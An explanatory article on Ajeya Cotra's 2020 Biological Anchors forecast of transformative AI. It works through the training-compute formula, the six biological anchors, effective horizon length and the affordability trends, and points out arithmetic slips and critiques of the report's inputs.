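# How anchor weights and horizon length shaped the Biological Anchors forecast of transformative AI

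## What did the Biological Anchors report claim, and how does its calculation work?

"Biological Anchors" is the usual short name for Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when artificial intelligence will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She wrote it as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose grants include research on the risks of advanced AI. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using the human brain and its evolution as yardsticks, and then estimated when somebody could pay for that much. Her median date was about 2050, meaning she thought there was an even chance that the computation would be affordable by then.

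The forecast became a common starting point for arguments about AI timelines. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, summarized it for lay readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* and called it the forecast he found most informative. Years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander called it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s, but judged that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

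Cotra never published the report as a finished work. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* is dated July 2020 and labelled a work in progress that does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. It grew out of discussions with two of the foundation's technical advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but she presents the conclusions as her own. When she released it for comment in a forum post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she wrote that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the key graphics on social media.

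The Biological Anchors report runs to over 200 pages with its appendices, split across four online documents. Part 1 sets out the framework and estimates how much computation a transformative model would need to run. Part 2 covers training data, Part 3 covers the six biological comparisons and how to combine them, and Part 4 covers dates and objections. The report came with a Python notebook for the compute estimates and a spreadsheet for the dates. Cotra filled in the spreadsheet three ways (best guess, conservative and aggressive), and readers who disagreed with an input could change it and get a different year.

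### What Cotra was forecasting

Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In economic terms, Cotra took this to mean a roughly tenfold increase in the world economy's growth rate, from about 3% a year to about 30%. She focused on one route to TAI, a "transformative model", which is a single trained AI model that would have this effect once people ran many copies of it. She forecast the year when some AI project could afford the computation to train one.

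That is a different event from the arrival of TAI, which could come earlier or later. In a 2022 visual summary of the report, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, called training one giant model an unusually brute-force approach. If a cleverer method exists, TAI could arrive before the brute-force one is affordable, so the forecast works as a soft upper bound. The bound is soft because regulation or a shortage of suitable data could delay a project even after the money and chips were available.

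One reason to base a forecast on computation is that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and began to outperform other approaches only when researchers could run them on more hardware. Epoch AI also compared a ten-billion-fold rise in computation since 2010 with a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. Computation is also easy to count, unlike data and algorithms. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, whereas FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so 10³⁴ FLOP is three OOM, or 1,000 times, more than 10³¹.

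Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She then asked in which year a project could afford that much, given better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets.

### How much computation a transformative model would need

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra used the human brain as a reference for how much computation training one might take. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and one can estimate, very roughly, how much computation produced it. That computation could cover one child's upbringing or the whole of animal evolution, and the two totals differ enormously. Cotra therefore made six estimates, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being the right guide.

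Four of the six use one formula:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- **F** is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second; for a model that reads text, the time it needs for three or four words.
- **H** is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds: how much experience the model must process, on average, to tell whether a change to it helps or hurts.
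- **P** is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets.
- **K** and **α** are constants that turn the parameter count into a quantity of training data. Cotra took α to be about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

The term K × P^α is the number of horizons of experience that training takes. Multiplying by H converts these horizons to subjective seconds, and multiplying by F converts the seconds to FLOP.

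Cotra applied the formula to a smaller problem, estimating the cost of training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. A person needs hours of play, so she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with F at 10¹¹ and P at 3 × 10⁹, and set K at 1,700. Raising P to the power 0.8 gives about 4 × 10⁷, and multiplying by K gives some 65 billion hour-long horizons of play. The total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. (Her printed sum has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but her total only follows from 3 × 10⁹.) She was not surprised that nobody had spent this much on a model that learns video games. With a one-minute horizon, the cost would have been one sixtieth as large.

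For the real problem, she used ranges instead of single numbers. The ranges for H are log-uniform, meaning that every factor of ten within them is equally likely. Her shortest range runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, so a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. Its median is about 32 seconds, compared with about 500 for a uniform distribution. Combining the ranges gives a distribution over training compute for each anchor. The medians below are for training with 2020 algorithms.

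- **Lifetime:** the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, raised by a factor for clumsier human engineering. Median 10²⁸ FLOP.
- **Short-horizon neural network:** a network somewhat more powerful than the brain, with a horizon of seconds to minutes. Median 10³¹.
- **Genome:** a model that does as much computation per subjective second as that network, but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Median 3 × 10³³.
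- **Medium-horizon neural network:** the same network with a horizon of minutes to days. Median 3 × 10³⁴.
- **Long-horizon neural network:** the same network with a horizon of weeks to decades. Median 10³⁸.
- **Evolution:** the computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Median 10⁴¹.

The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula, because they start from a total amount of training computation and need no estimate of the model's size or training data. Epoch AI's summary lists 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one, each a factor of ten away from the figure in Part 3 of Cotra's report.

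The anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude. Cotra combined the anchors into a mixture distribution by scaling each anchor's distribution by its weight and adding the results. Unlike an average, an equal mixture of two narrow distributions centred on 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ has two humps and very little probability at the midpoint of 10³³. Her six weights add up to 90%, and she assigned the other 10% to the possibility that the true requirement is larger than any of the anchors would suggest.

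Before combining the six anchors' probability distributions, Cotra reduced the probability they gave to low compute requirements. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if that much compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one and made a fortune. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The other four anchors hardly changed.

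### When somebody could afford it

Three trends close the gap between the computation that training needs and the amount a project can buy. In Epoch AI's account of Cotra's best guess, better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

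Suppose the requirement with 2020 algorithms is 10³⁴ FLOP, a little under the medium-horizon median. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, which she thought optimistic. If the price halves twice by 2025, a dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Her starting budget for 2025 was $1 billion. Suppose also that better algorithms halve the requirement every three years from 2025, and that the American economy, which was about $21 trillion in 2020, grows by 3% a year.

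| Year | FLOP per dollar | Budget of the largest run | FLOP that budget buys | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10³⁴ |
| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10³³ |
| 2045 | 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 10³² |
| 2047 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | $470 billion | 8 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³¹ |

On these inputs the model becomes affordable in 2047. By then, twenty-two years of better algorithms have cut the computation needed from 10³⁴ FLOP to less than a hundredth of that. Rising spending accounts for much of the early progress, growing 32-fold in the first decade. It reaches the 1% ceiling in the early 2040s and can then grow only as fast as the economy, which slows further progress. A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP would move the date to 2051, so at this stage a tenfold increase adds about four years.

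Cotra's spreadsheet does this for the whole mixture at once. For each year, it uses a single figure for the computation a project can afford. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by that year is the share of the requirement distribution, as reduced by then, that lies at or below that figure. Nearly all the spread in her dates therefore comes from uncertainty about the requirement. Each run uses one fixed path for prices and budgets, so seeing the effect of a different path requires the conservative or aggressive version.

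### The results

The best-guess version gives a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and does not reach 90% this century. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a later comparison with tournament forecasters' answers, gives 46% for 2050, a negligible difference.

The calculated median is 2052, but Cotra gave 2050 as her own median. According to Epoch AI, she wanted a round number that would not suggest too much precision. She also thought the curve's early probabilities were too high, because unforeseen bottlenecks could delay a project that had enough computation. She thought the late probabilities were too low, because by then researchers would probably have found ways to reach TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

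Cotra's probability for 2100, 78%, could not have exceeded 90%, because she assumed that TAI does not arrive this century if the requirement exceeds every anchor. The 12 points between 78% and 90% are cases in which one of the anchors is right but its requirement is still too expensive in 2100.

### Which inputs are measurements

Few of the report's inputs are measurements. The size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes, is one, and the computation used for AlphaStar is close to one. The 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency was measured in computer vision. The brain's speed is an estimate: Cotra's central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with a wide range around it. Her total for evolution depends on guesses about how many creatures were alive at a time and how much a worm's nervous system computes, and she wrote that she had not investigated these very thoroughly.

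Other inputs extend a measured trend well past its data. K and α come from networks that existed by 2020, and Cotra applied them to a model with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year. She ran the trends in chip prices and algorithms out to 2100, but the levels at which she stopped them were not based on a trend. She based the 1% of GDP figure on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

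The rest is judgement, as Cotra acknowledges. She allowed a transformative model ten times the brain's computation to reflect how sophisticated machine learning seemed in 2020. She set the lifetime anchor's median "somewhat arbitrarily" at three orders of magnitude above the brain's lifetime computation. She wrote that the anchor weights depend on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person, and she would have found 25% as defensible as 10% for the chance that every anchor is too low.

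One reader who commented on Cotra's forum post thought the report's great strength was that people could enter their own numbers, and compared it to a climate model. The reader argued that someone who believes data, not computation, is the bottleneck can still use the framework by shifting probability towards very high computation requirements. This is right about the structure, but it also means that the structure alone does not imply any particular decade, and that the 2050 forecast came from the values Cotra entered.

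Cotra called the effective horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and found anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Because the formula multiplies by H, all of that uncertainty carries over to the FLOP estimate.

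## Where does each anchor's compute figure come from?

Effective horizon length enters only four of the six anchors, and even those four start with an estimate of how fast the brain computes. Each anchor's figure comes from short arithmetic on a biological quantity, followed by choices about how to apply it to machines. Cotra had to make these choices because a computer program may use its computation better or worse than an animal does. Most of the room for disagreement is in these choices.

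### How fast the brain computes

Five of the anchors depend on how many FLOP per second a human brain performs. Cotra drew on a long report on the question that Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had finished a few months earlier. One way to reach his figure is to count synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, each passes on a signal very roughly once a second, and each signal counts as about one FLOP, which gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the forecast, *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, gives Carlsmith's range as 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

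In his full report, Carlsmith gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as his median for running one specific type of brain model, and he warns against reading it as the one figure "equivalent" to the brain. In a shorter post for Open Philanthropy, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, which might be very hard to create. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second is required.

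A V100, a $10,000 graphics chip of the time, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten of them would match a brain by Carlsmith's median estimate. Running a brain-sized model was already affordable in 2020, and the very large compute figures in the forecast are for training one.

### The penalty for human engineering

Cotra allowed for ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, two comparisons led to this tenfold penalty. One compared human inventions with evolved systems that do the same job. In a brief survey of such pairs, Paul Christiano found that the inventions typically use 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy than their natural counterparts and cost 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more to manufacture. The other compared AI models with animals that do a similar amount of computation. DeepMind's StarCraft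 program, for example, does about as much computation as a honeybee, and Cotra found the two about equally impressive. Alexander wrote that he had no idea what this meant, since bees and the program do different things.

For the neural-network anchors, the penalty raises training compute by more than the penalty itself. A model that does ten times the computation also has about ten times the parameters, and so needs about six times the data. Training compute therefore rises about 63-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, which Cotra rounds to 2.

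David Schneider-Joseph objected to the comparison with inventions in a 2026 comment, which Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. He gives Cotra's estimate as about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, plus or minus 1. Her reference points included dialysis machines against kidneys, solar panels against leaves, and the FLOP per watt of a V100. He argued that most of these had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and that someone using them 20 years earlier or later would have arrived at a very similar number and called it the present state of machine-learning algorithms.

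The forecast needs a compute requirement for 2020, because Cotra lowers the requirement to account for algorithmic progress from roughly that date onwards. A penalty without a date would leave the starting point undated. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had used the same reference points, reached a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP, and assumed that better algorithms halve it every three years. That forecaster would have expected the requirement to fall to about 10³² FLOP by 2020. A forecaster who first did the calculation in 2020 would start from 10³⁴ FLOP in that year, so the two would disagree by a factor of 100 on the same evidence.

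Alexander had not seen the point before and asked people who knew the report better whether everybody had missed it. The objection does not apply to all of the calculation. The honeybee comparison is loose, but it uses the AI systems of its day. The constants K and α come from networks that existed by 2020, so the estimate of training data is tied to a particular time even if the estimate of model size is not. The chip comparison would also have given a different result in 2000, when chips did far fewer FLOP per watt. That last defence is weak, though, because FLOP per watt is a property of hardware, and the penalty was supposed to reflect how well an algorithm uses each FLOP.

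The penalty in the final figures was also 1 OOM, smaller than the 2.5 OOM in Schneider-Joseph's comment, perhaps because of the honeybee comparison. His objection seems right about the comparison with inventions, and it could lower the neural-network medians by at most about 1.8 OOM, if the penalty were dropped altogether.

### From speed to parameters

The amount of data a model needs depends on its parameter count, so Cotra had to convert 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second into a number of parameters. A forward pass runs an input through a neural network once to produce an output, and typically takes 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter. She guessed that a transformative model would need between 0.1 and 10 passes a second. The lower part of that range fits if parameters resemble synapses, which fire 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four, so a model that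 handles a word or so per pass would need a few passes a second to match them. Human reaction times, about 250 milliseconds for most people and nearer 100 for fighter pilots, suggest 4 to 10 passes a second.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is 10¹⁵, the figure in Alexander's review. Cotra placed the parameter count 1.5 orders of magnitude below the FLOP figure, at about 3 × 10¹⁴, because she expected researchers to look for designs that use fewer parameters and so need less data. Her figure cuts the data requirement by a factor of about 2.5 compared with the midpoint.

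Designers don't have to keep to this ratio. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did a great deal of computation with few learned parameters, while Google's language model GShard uses only a small fraction of its parameters in each pass. Cotra was extrapolating from the most expensive networks of 2020.

The last input to the formula is the horizon length. Cotra used three ranges for it, with medians of about 32 subjective seconds, 8.8 subjective hours and one subjective year. With the figures above, the formula gives about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP per subjective second of horizon.

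### The genome

The genome anchor keeps the same model speed, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, but uses a smaller parameter count. Evolution searched over genomes, which are short, rather than adjusting each connection in a brain, and each genome then grew into a large brain. If researchers could search in the same way, they would need to fit only as many parameters as it takes to match the information in a genome.

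Each base pair in the human genome has one of four possible values and needs two bits, so the genome takes up about 750 megabytes. For the genome anchor, Cotra counted one parameter per byte, which gives 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, 400,000 times fewer than in the neural-network anchors. She set the horizon between about 1 and 32 subjective years, averaging about 5, because the effect of a genetic change on reproduction shows up only after a generation.

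Cotra said she left the byte count unadjusted for simplicity, and noted that a more careful version would account for what share of the genome concerns the brain. Astral Codex Ten raises the same doubt, pointing out that much of the genome codes for things like kidney proteins and that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times longer than a human's. Even if only a hundredth of the genome mattered, though, the training estimate would fall only about 40-fold.

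It is less clear what a genome-sized model would be in practice. A literal one would perform more than ten million FLOP per parameter per second, and Cotra doubted that researchers could design one within a few years. She preferred to interpret the model as an ordinary large network, with the genome's size indicating only how much of the training has to involve long horizons. Most of the data would then be short-horizon experience, which takes little compute, and the amount of compute-intensive long-horizon data would be about what the genome's size implies.

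She tested both readings with the video-game example. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so on this anchor a model that learns games as quickly as a person would also need enough long-horizon data for 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. She assumed one hour-long session per parameter and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. That comes to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost $2.7 million at her price, though she printed $2.25 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn new skills this way, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

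The test is weaker than it looks, because the anchor's own formula requires far more than one session per parameter. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ sessions, or 29 per parameter, at a cost of roughly $77 million. She was unsurprised that nobody had spent $200 million on the neural-network version. The $77 million is less than half of that, but a laboratory is still unlikely to have spent it casually.

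Multiplying the central values in the formula gives larger numbers than Cotra's medians. For the short-horizon anchor, the product is 2 × 10³² FLOP, 20 times her printed median of 10³¹. The product is about 7 times her median for the medium-horizon anchor, about twice for the long-horizon anchor, and about 10 times for the genome anchor. Her notebook combined whole distributions, and when some of these are skewed, the median of the result need not equal the product of the central values. This probably explains at least some of the gap, although she doesn't discuss it in Part 3 of her report.

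### One human lifetime

A person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar.

Cotra thought this far too low to use unadjusted, because models of the time had already trained on much more experience than a person gets in a lifetime without coming close to being transformative. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes, and OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota, trained for about 200.

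Cotra had other reasons to raise the lifetime anchor's figure. A lifetime of learning seemed to her more like manufacturing a thing than running it, and Christiano's survey had found that human inventions compare worst with nature's on manufacturing. Babies may also be born with a sense of faces, physical objects and language, which a model might have to learn from scratch. These reasons don't imply a particular number. She settled on three orders of magnitude, which raised the median to 10²⁷ FLOP.

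The distribution around that median is very wide, with a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude and a longer tail toward higher compute. Under this distribution, there is an even chance that a thousand lifetimes' worth of computation is enough, but the requirement could be much larger.

Even after the increase, the lifetime anchor is hard to reconcile with the neural-network anchors. At a horizon of one subjective second, the shortest Cotra considered, the formula's central values give more than a thousand times the lifetime anchor's 10²⁷ FLOP. She saw two ways the lifetime figure could still be right, but thought both unlikely. A much smaller model might be enough, running at perhaps a ten-thousandth of the assumed speed and learning from feedback within seconds, or a large model might learn from far less data than existing networks did.

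### All of evolution

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems by the computation going on in all animals' nervous systems at any one moment. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first neurons to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds.

The second number is based on nematodes, which are mostly tiny worms. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra assigned each worm 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ worms, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Today's seven billion humans add up to slightly less, about 7 × 10²⁴, and for nearly all of the period there were no humans. She therefore treated the average ancestor as a nematode in a population of 10²¹. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The 2026 retrospective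 on Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor, four orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure.

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor's figure by three orders of magnitude but left the evolution anchor's figure unchanged, although she believed that researchers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways. Animal populations grow as large as their habitats can feed, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can still die of bad luck, and an artificial environment could test for the desired ability more directly.

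She left the figure alone partly because it might be too low in other respects. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and for the smallest ancestors, simulating the DNA might take more compute than simulating the nervous system. Working out these effects would have taken time, and she described leaving the median unshifted as an "easy fudge" to make up for them.

She also considered that moving the evolution anchor down by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which is at 10³⁸. That seemed strange to her, because the evolution anchor is meant for people who expect training to be less efficient than current methods. This may be a sensible way to keep six scenarios in order, but it makes the evolution anchor's position depend partly on the long-horizon anchor's assumptions about horizons and parameters.

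Cotra instead accounted for her belief that less computation might be enough by giving the distribution a long tail toward smaller amounts. Astral Codex Ten was not worried about how crude the estimate is, arguing that evolution's total is useful only as an extreme upper bound.

### Removing what companies could already afford

Finally, Cotra reduced the probability of compute requirements so low that companies could already have met them. She removed all of the probability at 10²³ FLOP, about half at 10²⁵ and none at 10²⁷, with the share removed shrinking gradually with each order of magnitude. She then rescaled each distribution so that it again added up to 100%.

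The cut raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. When Cotra chose the weights, she also gave an anchor less weight the more probability it had lost to the cut. She described this as almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, but that anchor lost about 30% of its probability, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.4.

The size of the cut should depend on what companies in 2020 would have been willing to try. Cotra's case is strong near 10²³ FLOP, since several firms could have paid for hundreds of runs of that size. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost $10 billion, and nobody was going to risk that without good reason to expect a profit, so the absence of such a run is weak evidence about whether it would have worked. Cotra allows for this with a sliding scale, but the points where it starts and stops are her own choice.

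The cut also applies only to 2020, and after some years of algorithmic progress her distributions can include amounts smaller than 10²³ FLOP.

### From biology to the medians

Most of these adjustments raised the compute requirement and so pushed the forecast later. The main exceptions are the parameter count, which Cotra put below the middle of its range, and the low-compute tail on the evolution anchor. The horizons in the table are medians, except for the genome anchor's, which is the average she stated.

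| Anchor | Raw biological figure | Adjustment | Final median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP | Up 3 OOM for less efficient learning; the affordability cut adds about 1 more | 10²⁸ |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Speed up 1 OOM; 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters; horizon of 32 subjective seconds | 10³¹ |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes; brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Speed up 1 OOM; one parameter per byte; horizon of about 5 subjective years | 3 × 10³³ |
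| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | As for the short horizon, but with 8.8 subjective hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | As for the short horizon, but with 1 subjective year | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | 10¹⁶ s × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP | Median left unshifted; long tail towards smaller amounts | 10⁴¹ |

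## What is effective horizon length, and why did it span nine orders of magnitude?

The short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors differ only in effective horizon length, H, and Cotra had no measurement that could determine its value. Her range for H covers nine orders of magnitude, from one subjective second to about 32 years, while the range Scott Alexander quotes for the brain's speed covers four.

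### How long it takes to see whether a change helps

Training a network means making many small changes to its parameters and keeping the ones that improve its performance. The effective horizon length is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether one such change helps, and it depends heavily on what the network is learning.

A network that predicts the next word of a text has a horizon of about one word, or a third of a subjective second, because each word tests its predictions. If the network instead answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the horizon might be the length of the sentence, according to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*.

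Cotra gave the example of a network that handles customer service calls. A company could train it on text from the internet, then on transcripts of real calls, and then on ratings of how well it served each customer. Each rating covers a whole call, so the horizon could be as long as a call, often a few minutes. She guessed that it would be much shorter, because much of the training would go into learning to produce sensible English and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said.

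Games show a similar gap between the length of a task and its horizon. A match of DOTA takes about 20 minutes by Cotra's count, but OpenAI's program learned to win with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy over the whole match didn't matter much. Learning a new profession could have a horizon of months, because a researcher might have to let two networks study it for that long to find out which one learns faster.

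The horizon can also be longer than the task. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, quotes Cotra's list of things that lengthen it, which includes rare or noisy feedback, consequences that take a long time to appear, luck, and situations that seldom come up but matter a lot. A hand of poker lasts a minute or two, but luck decides so many hands that it could take thousands to tell a slightly better player from a slightly worse one.

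Effective horizon length is different from the "time horizons" published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, though readers today are more likely to know the latter. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a given success rate. It describes what a trained model can do, whereas effective horizon length is used to estimate the compute needed to train one. AI Futures Project also notes that the two definitions differ.

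### Why the horizon multiplies the cost

Cotra's formula multiplies by H because she expected that if judging each change took twice as much data, training would take twice as much data overall. When a reader of the draft asked why the relationship should be linear in general, she gave an artificial example. If somebody inserted a blank frame between every two frames of a StarCraft game, a network would have to process twice as many frames to learn the same things, and she expected the compute to double. She agreed, though, that uncertainty about the form of the relationship was a big deal.

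The table uses the earlier figure of about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP per subjective second of horizon, assumes a brain-sized network in every row, and varies only H. A network that only predicted words or played DOTA could be much smaller.

| What the training has to judge | Horizon | Compute for a brain-sized network |
|---|---|---|
| The next word | 0.3 seconds | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Play in DOTA | 2 minutes | 7 × 10³² FLOP |
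| Learning an unfamiliar video game | 1 hour | 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Learning a profession for three months | 8 million seconds | 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP |

The choice of horizon alone changes the cost by more than seven orders of magnitude.

### The three ranges

Cotra divided the full range into three parts, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, each three orders of magnitude wide. The bottom of the full range is close to the shortest horizons of the problems that researchers were already solving in 2020. The top, 32 years, is longer than a person in prehistoric conditions took to grow up and have children.

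| Anchor | Range of H, in subjective seconds | Median H | Cotra's median compute | Epoch AI's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10³ (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 10³² FLOP |
| Medium | 10³ to 10⁶ (12 days) | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 10⁶ to 10⁹ (32 years) | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁷ FLOP |

Part 3 of Cotra's report gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 subjective hours. This must be a slip for 12 days, since 8.8 hours is the median of the medium range. A range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would span 4.5 orders of magnitude instead of three, and its median would be about 65 days instead of the one year she states. Epoch AI gives the lower end as 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

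Cotra's and Epoch AI's compute medians probably differ only because of rounding. All three anchors share the same distributions for speed, parameters and data, so a thousandfold rise in H should raise the median by a factor of exactly a thousand. Cotra's printed medians rise about 3,000-fold at each step, and Epoch AI's rise about 300-fold. Medians of about 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ would fit the formula. On a log scale, the first and last of these are almost halfway between powers of ten, so each could easily be rounded either way. If that is the explanation, Cotra rounded the short median down to 10³¹ and the long one up to 10³⁸, while Epoch AI rounded them to 10³² and 10³⁷.

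### The case for long horizons

Cotra expected networks trained with short horizons to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of paid work. Her examples were customer service, scheduling, copy-editing, routine programming and factory jobs such as tying knots or folding. Programmers in 2020 were already using TabNine, a code-completion tool trained on about two million files.

A transformative model has to do far more than this. If a model finished in 2020 had raised the world's growth rate tenfold, the economy would have doubled by about 2024. Cotra saw two ways one model could have such an effect. It could replace workers across much of the economy, or it could speed up research on other powerful technologies by much more than tenfold. Either way, it would keep encountering things that were not in its training data and would have to learn them about as efficiently as a person does.

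Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, is far less efficient than that. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, whereas AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. Cotra suggested that people learn faster because they can reason about what new information implies, while gradient descent applies the same kind of small update to every data point. Decades of use had not made the procedure dramatically better at learning from little data, so she doubted that anyone would soon write a learning algorithm that matched a person. She expected researchers to use gradient descent to find a network with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning.

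She then asked how nature had produced good learners. Dogs, crows and octopuses can learn things their ancestors never encountered, and her best guess was that natural selection had improved this ability over hundreds of millions of generations. Selection compares two ways of learning by how well the animals that have them reproduce, and a generation lasted several months or years on average. She started by assuming that it would take about as long to tell which of two networks learns better. This argument relies on the length of a generation, not on the total computation of evolution, which the evolution anchor covers.

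Inferring horizon length from generation length is the weak step in the argument. Natural selection could act on learning ability only through its effects over an animal's whole life, but researchers can measure it directly, for example by giving two networks the same unfamiliar game and comparing their scores after an hour. The argument is stronger for abilities that take a long time to show, such as becoming good at a field of science, where an early lead may mean little. Cotra called the generation length a "naive" default and said the true figure could be much lower.

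She also described how long-horizon training might work. Many copies of a network would compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The hope was that this would reward general intelligence, as it may have done among early humans. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale in 2019, when teams of programs playing hide-and-seek developed strategies nobody had taught them. A network could also spend a few subjective years proving a theorem or writing a novel and be judged only at the end.

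With Cotra's central values, training takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ horizons, so a one-year horizon means 6 × 10¹⁴ subjective years of experience, more than a billion times what AlphaStar needed. Cotra expected that the network would have to run much faster than a person, at thousands of passes a second, because otherwise a single horizon would take too long in real time. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective year takes about nine hours.

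### What the video game was for

Meta-learning had not achieved much by 2020. Cotra knew of no network that had learned how to learn anything that takes a person more than a few minutes. GPT-3 could do many language tasks after seeing a few examples, but a person could understand most of these from the description and finish them in under a minute. To base a forecast on meta-learning, Cotra had to explain these limited results, and she attributed them to networks that were too small and horizons that were too short.

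She used the video-game estimate, which had a one-hour horizon and a cost of $200 million, to test whether cost could explain why nobody had trained such a network. She had chosen a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size because she had seen solid evidence of mice learning complicated behaviour and only ambiguous evidence for smaller animals. Her printed calculation uses the wrong parameter count. Following it exactly gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of about $4 billion, which would also explain why nobody had done so.

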